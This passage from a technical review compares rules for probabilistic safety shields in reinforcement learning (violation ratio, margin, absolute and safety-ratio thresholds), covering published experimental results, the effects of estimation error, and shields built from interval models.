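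The shields evaluate the random agent's mixture of actions by its average risk. Suppose three of four moves have no risk and the fourth has a risk of 0.2. An equal mixture has an average risk of 0.05, so a shield with a margin of 0.05 allows it, even though that shield would block the fourth move if the agent proposed it alone. The random agent's results therefore don't show which single actions a rule would allow.

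### The violation ratio matched the classical shield

In all 36 rows, the violation-ratio rule and the classical shield both kept the probability of a bad outcome at zero and allowed the same share of choices.

Heck and colleagues explain that zero risk was attainable from the initial state in all four models. The violation ratio then allows only actions with no risk and keeps the agent in states where this remains true, so the value of $\delta$ makes no difference as long as it is positive.

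The experiment therefore confirms a weakness of the violation ratio, but only in cases where the rule allows no risky actions. In a model where some risk is unavoidable from the start, such as a drone grid with wind in every cell, the rule would allow some risky actions, and how many would depend on $\delta$. These results can't show whether it would do better or worse than the other rules in such a model.

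### The margin rule was often too strict or too loose

The margin rule varied much more. In 10 of the 36 rows, it had the same results as the classical shield, and in 12 it allowed all the agent's choices, after rounding. It broke the run-level bound in 12 rows, including eight of those where it allowed everything.

| Model (nine rows each) | Same as classical | Allowed everything | In between | Broke $\nu$ |
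|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Power management | 0 | 9 | 0 | 7 |
| Small drone grid | 0 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Large drone grid | 3 | 0 | 6 | 2 |

One of the 12 violations was marginal, with a risk of 0.052 against a bound of 0.05. Others were large, especially for the greedy agent in the power-management model. The next table shows the greedy agent's results in all four models, with the probability of a bad outcome and the share of choices allowed in each cell. The last column shows the offline shield, which Heck and colleagues build from a log of the agent's choices and which keeps every policy within $\nu$.

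| Model | $\nu$ | Classical shield and violation ratio | Margin | Offline shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.05 | 0.000, 2.0% | 0.000, 2.0% | 0.000, 2.0% |
| Corridor | 0.1 | 0.000, 2.0% | 0.000, 2.0% | 0.100, 20.2% |
| Corridor | 0.2 | 0.000, 2.0% | 0.125, 73.5% | 0.125, 96.8% |
| Power management | 0.01 | 0.000, 77.1% | 0.479, 100% | 0.010, 79.2% |
| Power management | 0.05 | 0.000, 77.1% | 0.479, 100% | 0.050, 84.8% |
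| Power management | 0.2 | 0.000, 77.1% | 0.479, 100% | 0.097, 90.8% |
| Small drone grid | 0.01 | 0.000, 20.7% | 0.001, 21.1% | 0.010, 21.8% |
| Small drone grid | 0.05 | 0.000, 20.7% | 0.001, 21.1% | 0.050, 25.9% |
| Small drone grid | 0.2 | 0.000, 20.7% | 0.240, 100% | 0.200, 65.6% |
| Large drone grid | 0.01 | 0.000, 16.0% | 0.000, 16.0% | 0.000, 16.0% |
| Large drone grid | 0.05 | 0.000, 16.0% | 0.000, 16.0% | 0.050, 25.6% |
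| Large drone grid | 0.2 | 0.000, 16.0% | 0.139, 91.5% | 0.200, 74.3% |

In the power-management model with a bound of 0.01, the margin shield never interfered, and the agent's risk stayed at 0.479, almost 48 times the bound. The online shield, which starts without a log and updates itself after every run, allowed 79.0% of choices, and the agent's risk was 0.010.

Heck and colleagues calculated the margin shield's risk exactly with a model checker, but estimated the online shield's risk from simulated episodes of 50 steps. This matters in the power-management model, where much of the danger seems to come after step 50. The optimistic shield also allowed all the greedy agent's choices in that model, yet its simulated risk was only about 0.165. The offline shield is a fairer comparison because its risk of 0.010 also comes from the model checker. Even a risk of 0.165 would be far above the bound,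 so the conclusion doesn't change.

A rule can also increase risk while adding almost no freedom. For the random agent on the large drone grid with $\nu = 0.05$, the margin rule raised the share of allowed choices from the classical shield's 76.2% to 76.4%, while the risk rose from zero to 0.101. In the corridor with $\nu = 0.2$, the margin rule blocked 26.5% of the greedy agent's choices without lowering the agent's risk.

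### Where the margin rule did better

On the large drone grid with $\nu = 0.2$, the margin rule allowed the greedy agent more choices than the offline and online shields did, and at lower risk. It allowed 91.5% of choices with a risk of 0.139, while the online shield allowed 73.3% with a risk of 0.197. The unshielded agent had a risk of 0.912, so the margin rule prevented most failures.

The margin rule stayed within $\nu$ in 24 of the 36 rows. In those 24, it allowed a larger share of choices than the offline shield in eight, a smaller share in 13 and the same share in three. But in six of those eight rows, the agent would have met the bound without a shield. The other two rows were for the greedy agent on the large drone grid and the random agent on the small one, both with $\nu = 0.2$.

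The offline and online shields must keep every possible policy within the bound, including policies much worse than the one in the experiment, but the margin rule doesn't have to. Its risk of 0.139 applies to one greedy agent, and a different agent could exceed 0.2 behind the same shield. Once an agent has finished learning, though, a designer can calculate its risk behind the shield and accept the combination if that risk is low enough. The guarantee then covers only that agent, which may be all the designer needs.

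The offline shield also does badly when histories rarely repeat. On the small drone grid with $\nu = 0.2$, it allowed 72.2% of the random agent's choices, no more than the classical shield. A memoryless safe shield, which ignores the history, allowed 81.2% with a risk of 0.027, and the margin rule allowed 83.9% with a risk of 0.052. Permissions for exact histories probably help the random agent little because its histories vary so much.

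### The cost of the safer shields

The offline shields learned from one million steps of the agent's choices. In most cases with $\nu = 0.2$, the share of allowed choices was close to its final value after 40,000 steps, but the greedy agent on the small drone grid needed more steps.

The safer shields were slower and used more memory. On the small drone grid, the simulator handled about 2,600 choices per second with the margin shield, 1,600 with the offline shield and 700 with the online shield. The margin shield added 1.9 MB to the simulator's peak memory, and the online shield added 431.6 MB. Longer episodes slowed the online shield further, but even with 200 steps per episode, it took less than 4 milliseconds per choice on average. This overhead would be acceptable for a delivery drone that makes a few decisions per second. It may matter more in training, where a learning algorithm can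 need many millions of steps.

### How the thresholds were set

Heck and colleagues say the violation-ratio shield has a parameter that is hard to tune, but they give no value for $\delta$ or the margin in their account of the experiments. Omitting $\delta$ is harmless because every positive value would have produced the same results, but the margin matters much more. The code and original logs are in the *Artifact supplement for "Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs"* (2026), though its description does not give the margin either.

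The margin shield's results often change with $\nu$ even when the model and the agent stay the same, so Heck and colleagues presumably adjusted the margin to the bound. They may have set $\varepsilon = \nu$. This would explain the results in the corridor, where the timid agent's unshielded risk is 0.125 and the margin shield blocked nearly everything at $\nu = 0.1$ but allowed everything at $\nu = 0.2$.

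It would also fit the power-management results. If $\varepsilon = 0.01$, each allowed choice can add at most 0.01 to the risk of the run, so reaching 0.479 takes at least 48 choices, and the agent makes 50 in the measured part of the episode alone.

If the margin did equal $\nu$, the same setting was too strict in one model and too loose in another, so no fixed conversion from $\nu$ to $\varepsilon$ can suit both. With $\nu = 0.05$, the shield allowed 2% of the greedy agent's choices in the corridor and 100% in the power-management model, probably because the corridor has a few very risky choices while the power-management model has many slightly risky ones.

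### What the results imply for absolute rules

None of the eight shields used a plain absolute rule. The margin results provide some evidence about one, because a margin of $\varepsilon$ and an absolute bound of $\lambda = \varepsilon$ allow the same maximum risk in any state where the lowest available risk is zero. Every run in this experiment starts in such a state.

In the 10 rows where the margin shield matched the classical one, the agent's risk was zero to three decimal places, so it practically never entered a state with unavoidable risk. An absolute rule with the same threshold would have made practically the same decisions there, and so would have been as strict as the classical shield.

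In the other 26 rows, the two rules can allow different actions once the agent has taken a risk. Suppose an agent takes an action with a risk of 0.01 and arrives in a state where the lowest available risk is also 0.01. A margin of 0.01 allows an action with a risk of 0.02 there, while an absolute bound of 0.01 allows only the safest action.

The rules do not diverge if each danger passes at once. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of an immediate crash and otherwise returns the agent to a state with no unavoidable risk. Both rules allow this action every time, and after 65 repetitions the probability of a crash is

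$$1 - 0.99^{65} \approx 0.48.$$

An absolute rule could therefore fail as badly as the margin rule did in the power-management model. Heck and colleagues did not test an absolute rule in that model, and whether it would fail there depends on how the danger builds up.

### Earlier experiments with and without a shield

The first experiments with probabilistic shields tested whether a shield helps an agent learn, rather than how much freedom it leaves. Jansen and colleagues trained Pac-Man agents for 300 games in each of four mazes. The agent earned 10 points for each dot, lost a point for each step, gained 500 for collecting all the dots and lost 500 if a ghost caught it. A game ended only when Pac-Man won or a ghost caught it, so the share of lost games is also the run-level violation rate.

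| Maze and ghosts | Games lost without a shield | Games lost with a shield | Average score without a shield | Average score with a shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7, one | 96% | 16% | −360 | 535 |
| 17 × 6, two | 96% | 60% | −196 | 254 |
| 17 × 10, three | 99% | 93% | −221 | −41 |
| 27 × 25, four | 100% | 100% | −129 | 340 |

In the largest maze, the shield raised the score by almost 470 points. To the precision of the published figures, however, it did not reduce the run-level violation rate, which is the share of games in which a ghost caught Pac-Man. Pac-Man survived longer and collected more dots before being caught, so the shield would look very successful if judged by reward alone.

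Jansen and colleagues' second case study was a warehouse where a forklift has to collect packages and take them to an exit without colliding with other forklifts. They varied how much of the warehouse the shield covered. Without a shield, the forklift completed 16% of its training runs. With a shield at the two crossings nearest the exit, it completed 31%, and with a shield at the nearest eight, 71%. Shielding more of the warehouse than that had very little effect.

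The warehouse results suggest that a designer can leave the agent free in most places and block actions only where collisions are likely. This allows more freedom without changing the threshold.

Neither case study compares thresholds, and Jansen and colleagues don't state the value of $\delta$ or how many choices the shield blocked. The agents judged a situation by only a few features, such as the distance to the nearest dot and whether a collision was imminent, and Jansen and colleagues call the results "basic reflex controllers". An agent with better foresight might gain less from a shield.

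In *Online Shielding*, Könighofer and colleagues tested the two-player version of Snake, first with a simple learning agent and later with a deep neural network. They used the later experiments to test whether an agent that trains behind a shield learns a safe policy of its own. Shielded agents performed better during training in every case, but in most experiments their final policies were less safe than those of agents trained without a shield.

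Könighofer and colleagues explain that an agent normally learns to avoid a dangerous action by trying it and receiving a penalty. If the shield always blocks the action, the agent never receives the penalty and may keep treating the action as a good choice. They therefore tried informed shields, which penalize the agent for each action they block, with several thresholds for blocking. The final policies were still mostly less safe. They conclude that the shield needs to stay on after training.

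The informed shields used different thresholds, but the main comparison is again between agents with and without a shield. The result still matters for choosing a threshold, because a designer can't rely on a strict threshold during training to teach the agent to be safe after the shield is removed.

The drone demonstration with limits of 0, 0.03 and 0.05 came closer to testing thresholds, but it did not include a relative rule.

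### Loosening a shield when the agent is stuck

Jansen and colleagues use iterative weakening, which lowers $\delta$ by a fixed step while the agent is making no progress. Each step loosens the shield more when $\delta$ is smaller. Lowering $\delta$ from 0.9 to 0.8 raises the limit from 1.11 to 1.25 times the lowest available risk, while lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the limit from 5 to 10 times. Multiplying $\delta$ by a constant such as 0.9 at each step would be more predictable, because each step would raise the limit by about 11%.

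The method also needs a definition of progress, which Jansen and colleagues say requires knowledge of the task. If the score has not risen for 20 steps, the shield may be too strict, but Pac-Man may also be right to wait for a ghost to pass. Weakening the shield then encourages the wrong move. A learning agent might also learn that standing still makes riskier actions available.

A designer could also temporarily weaken the other rules by raising $\lambda$ or $\varepsilon$, or lowering $\rho$. Unlike a lower positive $\delta$, these changes can allow more actions in states where the lowest available risk is zero. But each change also allows more risk in the rest of the run. Limiting how often the shield can be weakened would at least bound that extra risk.

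Jansen and colleagues used iterative weakening in their experiments but did not report results with a fixed $\delta$, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the shield and how much from weakening it. Pac-Man may even have lost some games because of the weakening.

### Choosing a setting by measurement

Users of Pranger and Könighofer's library must supply the probability threshold. A designer with a finished agent can choose it by testing several values. For each value, a model checker can calculate the shielded agent's run-level risk, its expected reward and the share of its choices that the shield allows. The designer can then discard every value that breaks $\nu$ and keep the remaining one with the highest expected reward.

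There may be few settings to test. The margin rule changes its decision about an action only when $\varepsilon$ passes that action's avoidable risk, so all values between two neighbouring avoidable risks produce the same shield. In the example with states X and Y, the margin rule has three possible results for an agent that always proposes the fast action:

| Margin | Fast action allowed in | Risk of the run |
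|---|---|---|
| Below 0.04 | Neither state | 0.10 |
| From 0.04 to just below 0.10 | X | 0.12 |
| 0.10 or more | X and Y | 0.17 |

If $\nu = 0.15$, the best margin leaves 0.03 of the permitted risk unused. When $0 < \delta \le 2/3$, the violation ratio allows the fast action only in Y, which uses all of the permitted risk. Which rule earns more reward at the same bound depends on where the fast action adds more reward.

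If the agent is still learning, the designer has to retrain it at each setting, because the shield affects what the agent learns. If the agent learns on real equipment, violations during training count too. The designer can reduce them by starting with a strict setting in simulation and loosening it gradually, but the result holds only for agents that behave like the ones tested.

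## Thresholds computed from an estimated model

All the calculations so far use exact action risks. In practice, people often have to estimate the transition probabilities from data, and the errors affect the four rules differently.

### How an error changes each rule's decision

Suppose a state has two actions with true risks of 0.001 and 0.003, and each estimate can be off by 0.001 in either direction. The violation-ratio rule of Jansen and colleagues allows the riskier action if $r^{\ast}/r$ is at least $\delta$. The true ratio is 1/3, but the estimated ratio can be anything from 0 to 1, so for every positive $\delta$ the shield could allow or block the action. An absolute bound of 0.05 correctly allows both actions, because no estimate exceeds 0.004. A margin of 0.05 and a safety ratio of 0.95 also correctly allow both in this example.

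Let $\eta$ be the largest error in any action's estimated risk. The lowest estimated risk is then within $\eta$ of the true minimum $r^{\ast}$. An absolute test uses one estimate, so estimation error can change its decision only if the action's true risk is within $\eta$ of the threshold $\lambda$. A relative test uses two estimates, because its ceiling also depends on the estimate of $r^{\ast}$.

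| Rule | Largest error in the ceiling | Distance from the true ceiling within which the decision can change |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 0 | $\eta$ |
| Margin | $\eta$ | $2\eta$ |
| Safety ratio | $\rho\eta$ | $(1+\rho)\eta$ |
| Violation ratio | $\eta/\delta$ | $(1+1/\delta)\eta$ |

With $\delta = 0.5$, the true upper limit on the violation ratio in the example is 0.002, and the decision is uncertain for every risk up to 0.005.

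Small samples make this worse. Suppose an agent has tried one action ten times without a failure and another 1,000 times with one failure. The observed failure rates are 0 and 0.001, so the violation ratio blocks the well-tested action for every positive $\delta$. But an action that fails 5% of the time has a 60% chance of not failing in ten trials.

A prior can correct this by acting like a set of imaginary observations. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen use one in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*. In one of their test environments, it adds four imaginary observations of each possible outcome. If each action can only succeed or fail, the estimates become 4/18 ≈ 0.22 for the action with ten trials and 5/1,008 ≈ 0.005 for the other.

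The lowest estimated risk also tends to be too low. Suppose two actions both have a true risk of 0.02, and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.03. If the errors are independent, the lower estimate is 0.01 three times out of four, and its average is 0.015. Value iteration carries this underestimate back to earlier states, so it affects the absolute rule too.

### Errors that the actions share

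The two errors in a relative test can also cancel. Suppose an agent faces an unavoidable crash risk at each of 100 steps, estimated at 0.1% per step, but the true risk could be 0.05% or 0.15%. The agent can also take an action with a 2% chance of an immediate crash. If it does not crash, the usual risk applies. The table shows the quantity each rule tests for this action.

| Rule | Quantity tested | 0.05% per step | 0.1% per step | 0.15% per step |
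|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | $r$ | 0.067 | 0.112 | 0.155 |
| Violation ratio | $r^{\ast}/r$ | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Safety ratio | $(1-r)/(1-r^{\ast})$ | 0.980 | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| Margin | $r - r^{\ast}$ | 0.019 | 0.017 | 0.016 |

An absolute bound of 0.1 allows the action in one case and blocks it in the others. The safety ratio and the margin hardly change, because the error in the background risk affects every action about equally. So an absolute test is more robust to separate errors in each action's risk, as long as the risks are far from $\lambda$, while a margin or a safety ratio is more robust to an error in a danger that every action shares. Such a shared error can be large over a long horizon.

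### Ranges instead of single probabilities

An interval MDP gives a range for each transition probability instead of a single number. The true probabilities can be any values within these ranges, as long as they add up to 1. Each action has an upper risk $\overline{r}(s,a)$, which assumes the worst probabilities in the ranges, and a lower risk $\underline{r}(s,a)$, which assumes the best. Both assume that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards.

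The calculation is value iteration with one extra step:

$$\overline{r}_h(s,a) = \max_{P} \sum_{s'} P(s')\,\overline{r}^{\ast}_{h-1}(s'), \qquad \overline{r}^{\ast}_h(s) = \min_a \overline{r}_h(s,a).$$

The maximum is taken over every distribution $P$ that fits the ranges. It can be found by giving each next state the lowest probability in its range, then adding the remaining probability to the most dangerous next state until it reaches the top of its range, then to the next most dangerous, and so on. The lower risk is found the same way, but starting with the safest next state.

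Suppose an action leads to a bad state with probability 0 to 0.05, to a state with a risk of 0.2 with probability 0.1 to 0.4, and otherwise to a state with no risk, with probability 0.5 to 0.9. The worst distribution (0.05, 0.4, 0.55) gives an upper risk of 0.13, and the best (0, 0.1, 0.9) gives a lower risk of 0.02. PRISM and Storm can calculate these values.

Galesloot and colleagues obtain the ranges from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed frequency is likely to be from the true probability. After $N$ trials of an action, the range extends on each side of the estimate by

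$$w = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/c)}{2N}},$$

where $c$ is the permitted chance that the range misses the true value. For all the ranges in a model to be right with 90% confidence, they divide the remaining 10% among the transitions. In a model with 1,000 transitions, $c$ is 0.0001. The range is then the estimate plus or minus 0.22 after 100 trials, 0.07 after 1,000 and 0.02 after 10,000.

At that rate, an action that never fails needs almost 2,000 trials before the upper end of the range for its probability of immediate failure falls to 0.05. Hoeffding's inequality is especially inefficient for rare events. An action with a 5% failure rate has less than a one in 10,000 chance of going 180 trials without a failure, so a method suited to rare events would need about a tenth of the data. Galesloot and colleagues acknowledge that tighter ranges are possible and say they chose Hoeffding's inequality for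 its simplicity.

Before any data are collected, the ranges run from almost 0 to 1. Calculating the upper risk then amounts to solving the game used by the classical shield, in which the environment can choose any possible outcome. Data gradually limit what the environment can do.

### Which ends of the ranges to compare

An absolute rule that tests the upper risk allows an action when $\overline{r}(s,a) \le \lambda$. If the ranges are correct, the true risk of each allowed action is also at most $\lambda$, but more states may have no allowed action.

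A relative rule needs a range for the action's risk and another for the lowest available risk. To be sure that an action passes the true test, a cautious shield has to compare the action's upper risk with the lowest lower risk, $\underline{r}^{\ast}(s)$. The violation-ratio and margin tests become

$$\delta \cdot \overline{r}(s,a) \le \underline{r}^{\ast}(s) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \overline{r}(s,a) \le \underline{r}^{\ast}(s) + \varepsilon.$$

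These tests can block even the safest action. Suppose one action's risk is between 0.01 and 0.04 and every other action's risk is at least 0.10. With $\delta = 0.5$, the violation-ratio test compares 0.02 with 0.01 and blocks the safest action. A margin of 0.02 blocks it as well, because 0.04 exceeds 0.03. For the margin rule, at least one action passes exactly when

$$\overline{r}^{\ast}(s) - \underline{r}^{\ast}(s) \le \varepsilon,$$

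so the uncertainty about the lowest available risk has to fit within the margin.

Comparing each action only with the other actions would fix this example, since an action can't be riskier than itself. But if two actions each have a risk between 0 and 0.10, neither is certain to be within 0.02 of the other, so the shield still blocks both.

The remaining option is to compare different ends of the ranges. Suppose action A has a risk between 0 and 0.10, B between 0.03 and 0.05, and C between 0.08 and 0.12. With a margin of 0.02, the four possible comparisons give four different results:

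| Risk tested | Compared with | Ceiling | Allowed actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | Lowest lower risk | 0.02 | None |
| Upper | Lowest upper risk | 0.07 | B |
| Lower | Lowest lower risk | 0.02 | A |
| Lower | Lowest upper risk | 0.07 | A and B |

Using upper risks on both sides always leaves at least one action allowed, but the guarantee no longer holds. If A's true risk is 0 and B's is 0.05, the shield forces the agent to accept 0.05 of avoidable risk, even though the margin is 0.02. Comparing upper risks favours actions with plenty of data, while comparing lower risks favours actions with little data.

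The cautious comparison also ignores errors that the actions share. In the 100-step example, the risky action has an upper risk of 0.155 and the lowest lower risk is 0.049, a gap of 0.106. But the true gap is at most 0.019, because both actions have the same background risk.

### Learning the model during training

*Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (2020) describes a shield that updates its estimates while the system runs. At regular intervals, the method builds a new model from these estimates and replaces the shield.

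Tappler and colleagues apply the same idea to an agent that is still learning. Their method must learn the model's structure as well as its probabilities. During training, the shield treats untried actions as harmless, which lets the agent explore them, but the final shield treats them as unsafe. In tests on 24 slippery grids, with 30 repetitions each, the models improved and the shields prevented more falls as the agents explored more.

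They use point estimates and prove no guarantee for a finite amount of data. However, their safety-ratio rule allows risks of up to 5% even when a completely safe move is available, so a small estimation error rarely matters. Under the violation ratio, a single observed fall could be enough to block a move in the same situation.

Brorholt and colleagues assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. Their shield uses an absolute bound of 0.05 with a near-safest fallback, and by default it tests upper risks. They rebuild it every 1,000 training runs.

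They compare Hoeffding ranges with single estimates and with a method that starts from a prior range and narrows it quickly. In this faster method, the prior counts as ten observations if the data fit it and as five if they don't. For example, suppose the prior range is 0.1 to 0.9 and a transition occurs in 30 of 100 trials. The new limits are

$$\frac{10 \times 0.1 + 30}{110} \approx 0.28 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{10 \times 0.9 + 30}{110} \approx 0.35.$$

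With $c = 0.0001$, the Hoeffding range would be 0.08 to 0.52. The faster method gives no statistical guarantee, and its range here is narrower than an ordinary 95% confidence interval (about 0.21 to 0.39). The faster method is still the default. Hoeffding ranges need more data, and Brorholt and colleagues found that they sometimes remained too imprecise.

The table shows the average results of 100 repetitions with the default settings. The last column is the final policy's probability of an unsafe run.

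| Environment | States | Task | Reward | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 1,665 | Keep a vertical distance from a plane that changes altitude at random | 14.89 | 8.3% |
| Antlion | 400 | Get past a predator without slipping towards it | 5.27 | 4.5% |
| Sinkholes | 400 | Reach goals while avoiding holes | 57.05 | 3.6% |
| Crossroads | 202 | Choose between a safe road and a dangerous one | 5.12 | 0.0% |
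| Gravity | 2,000 | Visit checkpoints without crashing into a gravity well | 8.27 | 3.9% |

Brorholt and colleagues compare these agents with an unshielded agent that is penalized for violations and with an agent whose shield uses the true probabilities. In the gravity environment, the unshielded agent earned a reward of 30.35, but 99.2% of its runs were unsafe. The agent with the exact shield earned 19.86 with a risk of 4.5%. With a learned model, the agent earned less than half of that reward at a similar level of safety. With Hoeffding ranges, the final policy was completely safe, but its reward was −2.56.

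In the aircraft environment, the risk was 8.3%, above the bound of 5%. The fallback made most of the decisions there, and it compares upper risks with the lowest upper risk. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent finds an imperfect route early and visits it often, which narrows the ranges along it. The shield then keeps the agent on this route even if an untested one is safer. Testing lower risks instead encourages the agent to explore, and led to safer policies in this environment.

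The fallback can also allow every action at the start. If the ranges run from almost 0 to 1 and the imaginary opponent can force a bad outcome within the horizon, every action has an upper risk close to 1 and is therefore within 0.01 of the safest.

Later on, the shield can be too strict to let the agent gather the data that would loosen it. Brorholt and colleagues therefore make the agent take a random action 5% of the time, without checking it against the shield. When they restricted these random choices to actions the shield allowed, the agent missed better routes in the antlion and gravity environments. But a run of 100 steps has a 99% chance of including at least one unchecked choice, so the bound doesn't hold during training.

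Rebuilding the shield more often did not reliably help. With a new shield every 250 runs instead of every 1,000, the antlion agent's reward fell from 5.27 to −10.74 and its risk rose from 4.5% to 9.7%. In the sinkholes environment, reward rose from 57.05 to 78.71, but risk also rose, from 3.6% to 5.4%.

### Building a shield from a fixed dataset

Offline learning avoids the risk of exploration because the agent learns only from data that an existing policy collected. The agent can't try an action to find out how safe it is, so the shield has to handle any gaps in the data.

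Galesloot and colleagues use an absolute bound $\theta$ on the upper risk. Their specification requires the agent to reach a target without entering an unsafe state, so never reaching the target also counts as a failure. They prove that if every state has an action that meets the bound, then with at least 90% confidence, every allowed action has a true risk of at most $\theta$. This holds because, with that confidence, all the ranges contain the true probabilities, so no true risk exceeds its upper risk.

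This guarantee covers each action under the safest continuation, not the whole run, so the risks of allowed actions can still add up. It also doesn't cover states where the shield uses its fallback. In the experiments, Galesloot and colleagues centre each range on an estimate that includes the prior, whereas Hoeffding's inequality applies to the observed frequency alone. With little data, the prior can shift the range, so the true confidence may be below 90%.

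They tested the shield with two algorithms that try to improve on the policy that collected the data. One keeps the old policy's behaviour wherever an action has too few observations. That is dangerous if the old policy was unsafe, so the shielded version first removes the blocked actions from the old policy and divides their probability equally among the rest.

| Environment | States | Bound $\theta$ | Fallback margin |
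|---|---|---|---|
| Random MDPs | 50 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Wet Chicken, a boat near a waterfall | 26 | 0.2 | 0.05 or 0.5 |
| Frozen Lake, a grid with holes | 64 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Pac-Man | About 118,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The paper gives two values for the Wet Chicken margin. The difference matters because the fallback would block very little with a margin of 0.5.

Galesloot and colleagues repeated each experiment 1,000 times. The shield helped most with small datasets. In Pac-Man, the average of the worst ten shielded runs was better than the average of all unshielded runs at every dataset size. In Frozen Lake, policies learned from small datasets never reached the goal with or without the shield, but the shielded policies avoided the holes, while the unshielded ones sometimes chose unsafe actions.

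These results don't test whether the policies respected $\theta$. Galesloot and colleagues judge safety from the reward, which can be negative only if the agent sometimes enters an unsafe state, but the agent can also enter unsafe states when the reward is positive. In Pac-Man, the fallback probably also made many of the decisions. Because the model has so many transitions, an estimate needs roughly 80,000 observations of an action to be within one percentage point of the true probability at the required confidence.

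Galesloot and colleagues also found that a fixed bound becomes looser as the dataset grows. Suppose an action's upper risk exceeds its true risk by 0.15. A bound of 0.2 then allows only true risks up to 0.05. If more data reduce the excess to 0.02, the same bound allows true risks up to 0.18. Because they had chosen bounds that worked well for small datasets, the old policy with the shield performed worse with more data in some environments. A designer who wants to limit the true risk to 0.05 should set $\theta$ to 0.05 and accept that the shield will rely on its fallback until there are enough data.

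*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses a learned model with ranges, but its shield restricts the agent to policies that meet a bound for the whole run under every model within those ranges. This guarantee holds with a chosen confidence during and after training, and the agent's reward can approach the optimum as the model improves.

The confidence level matters as much as the bound. With 90% confidence and a run-level bound of 0.05, the overall probability of failure could be as high as

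$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.05 = 0.145,$$

because nothing limits the risk if the ranges are wrong. With 99% confidence and a bound of 0.04, the figure is just under 0.05. The extra confidence is fairly cheap. In the model with 1,000 transitions, it takes only about 23% more data to keep the Hoeffding ranges at the same width.
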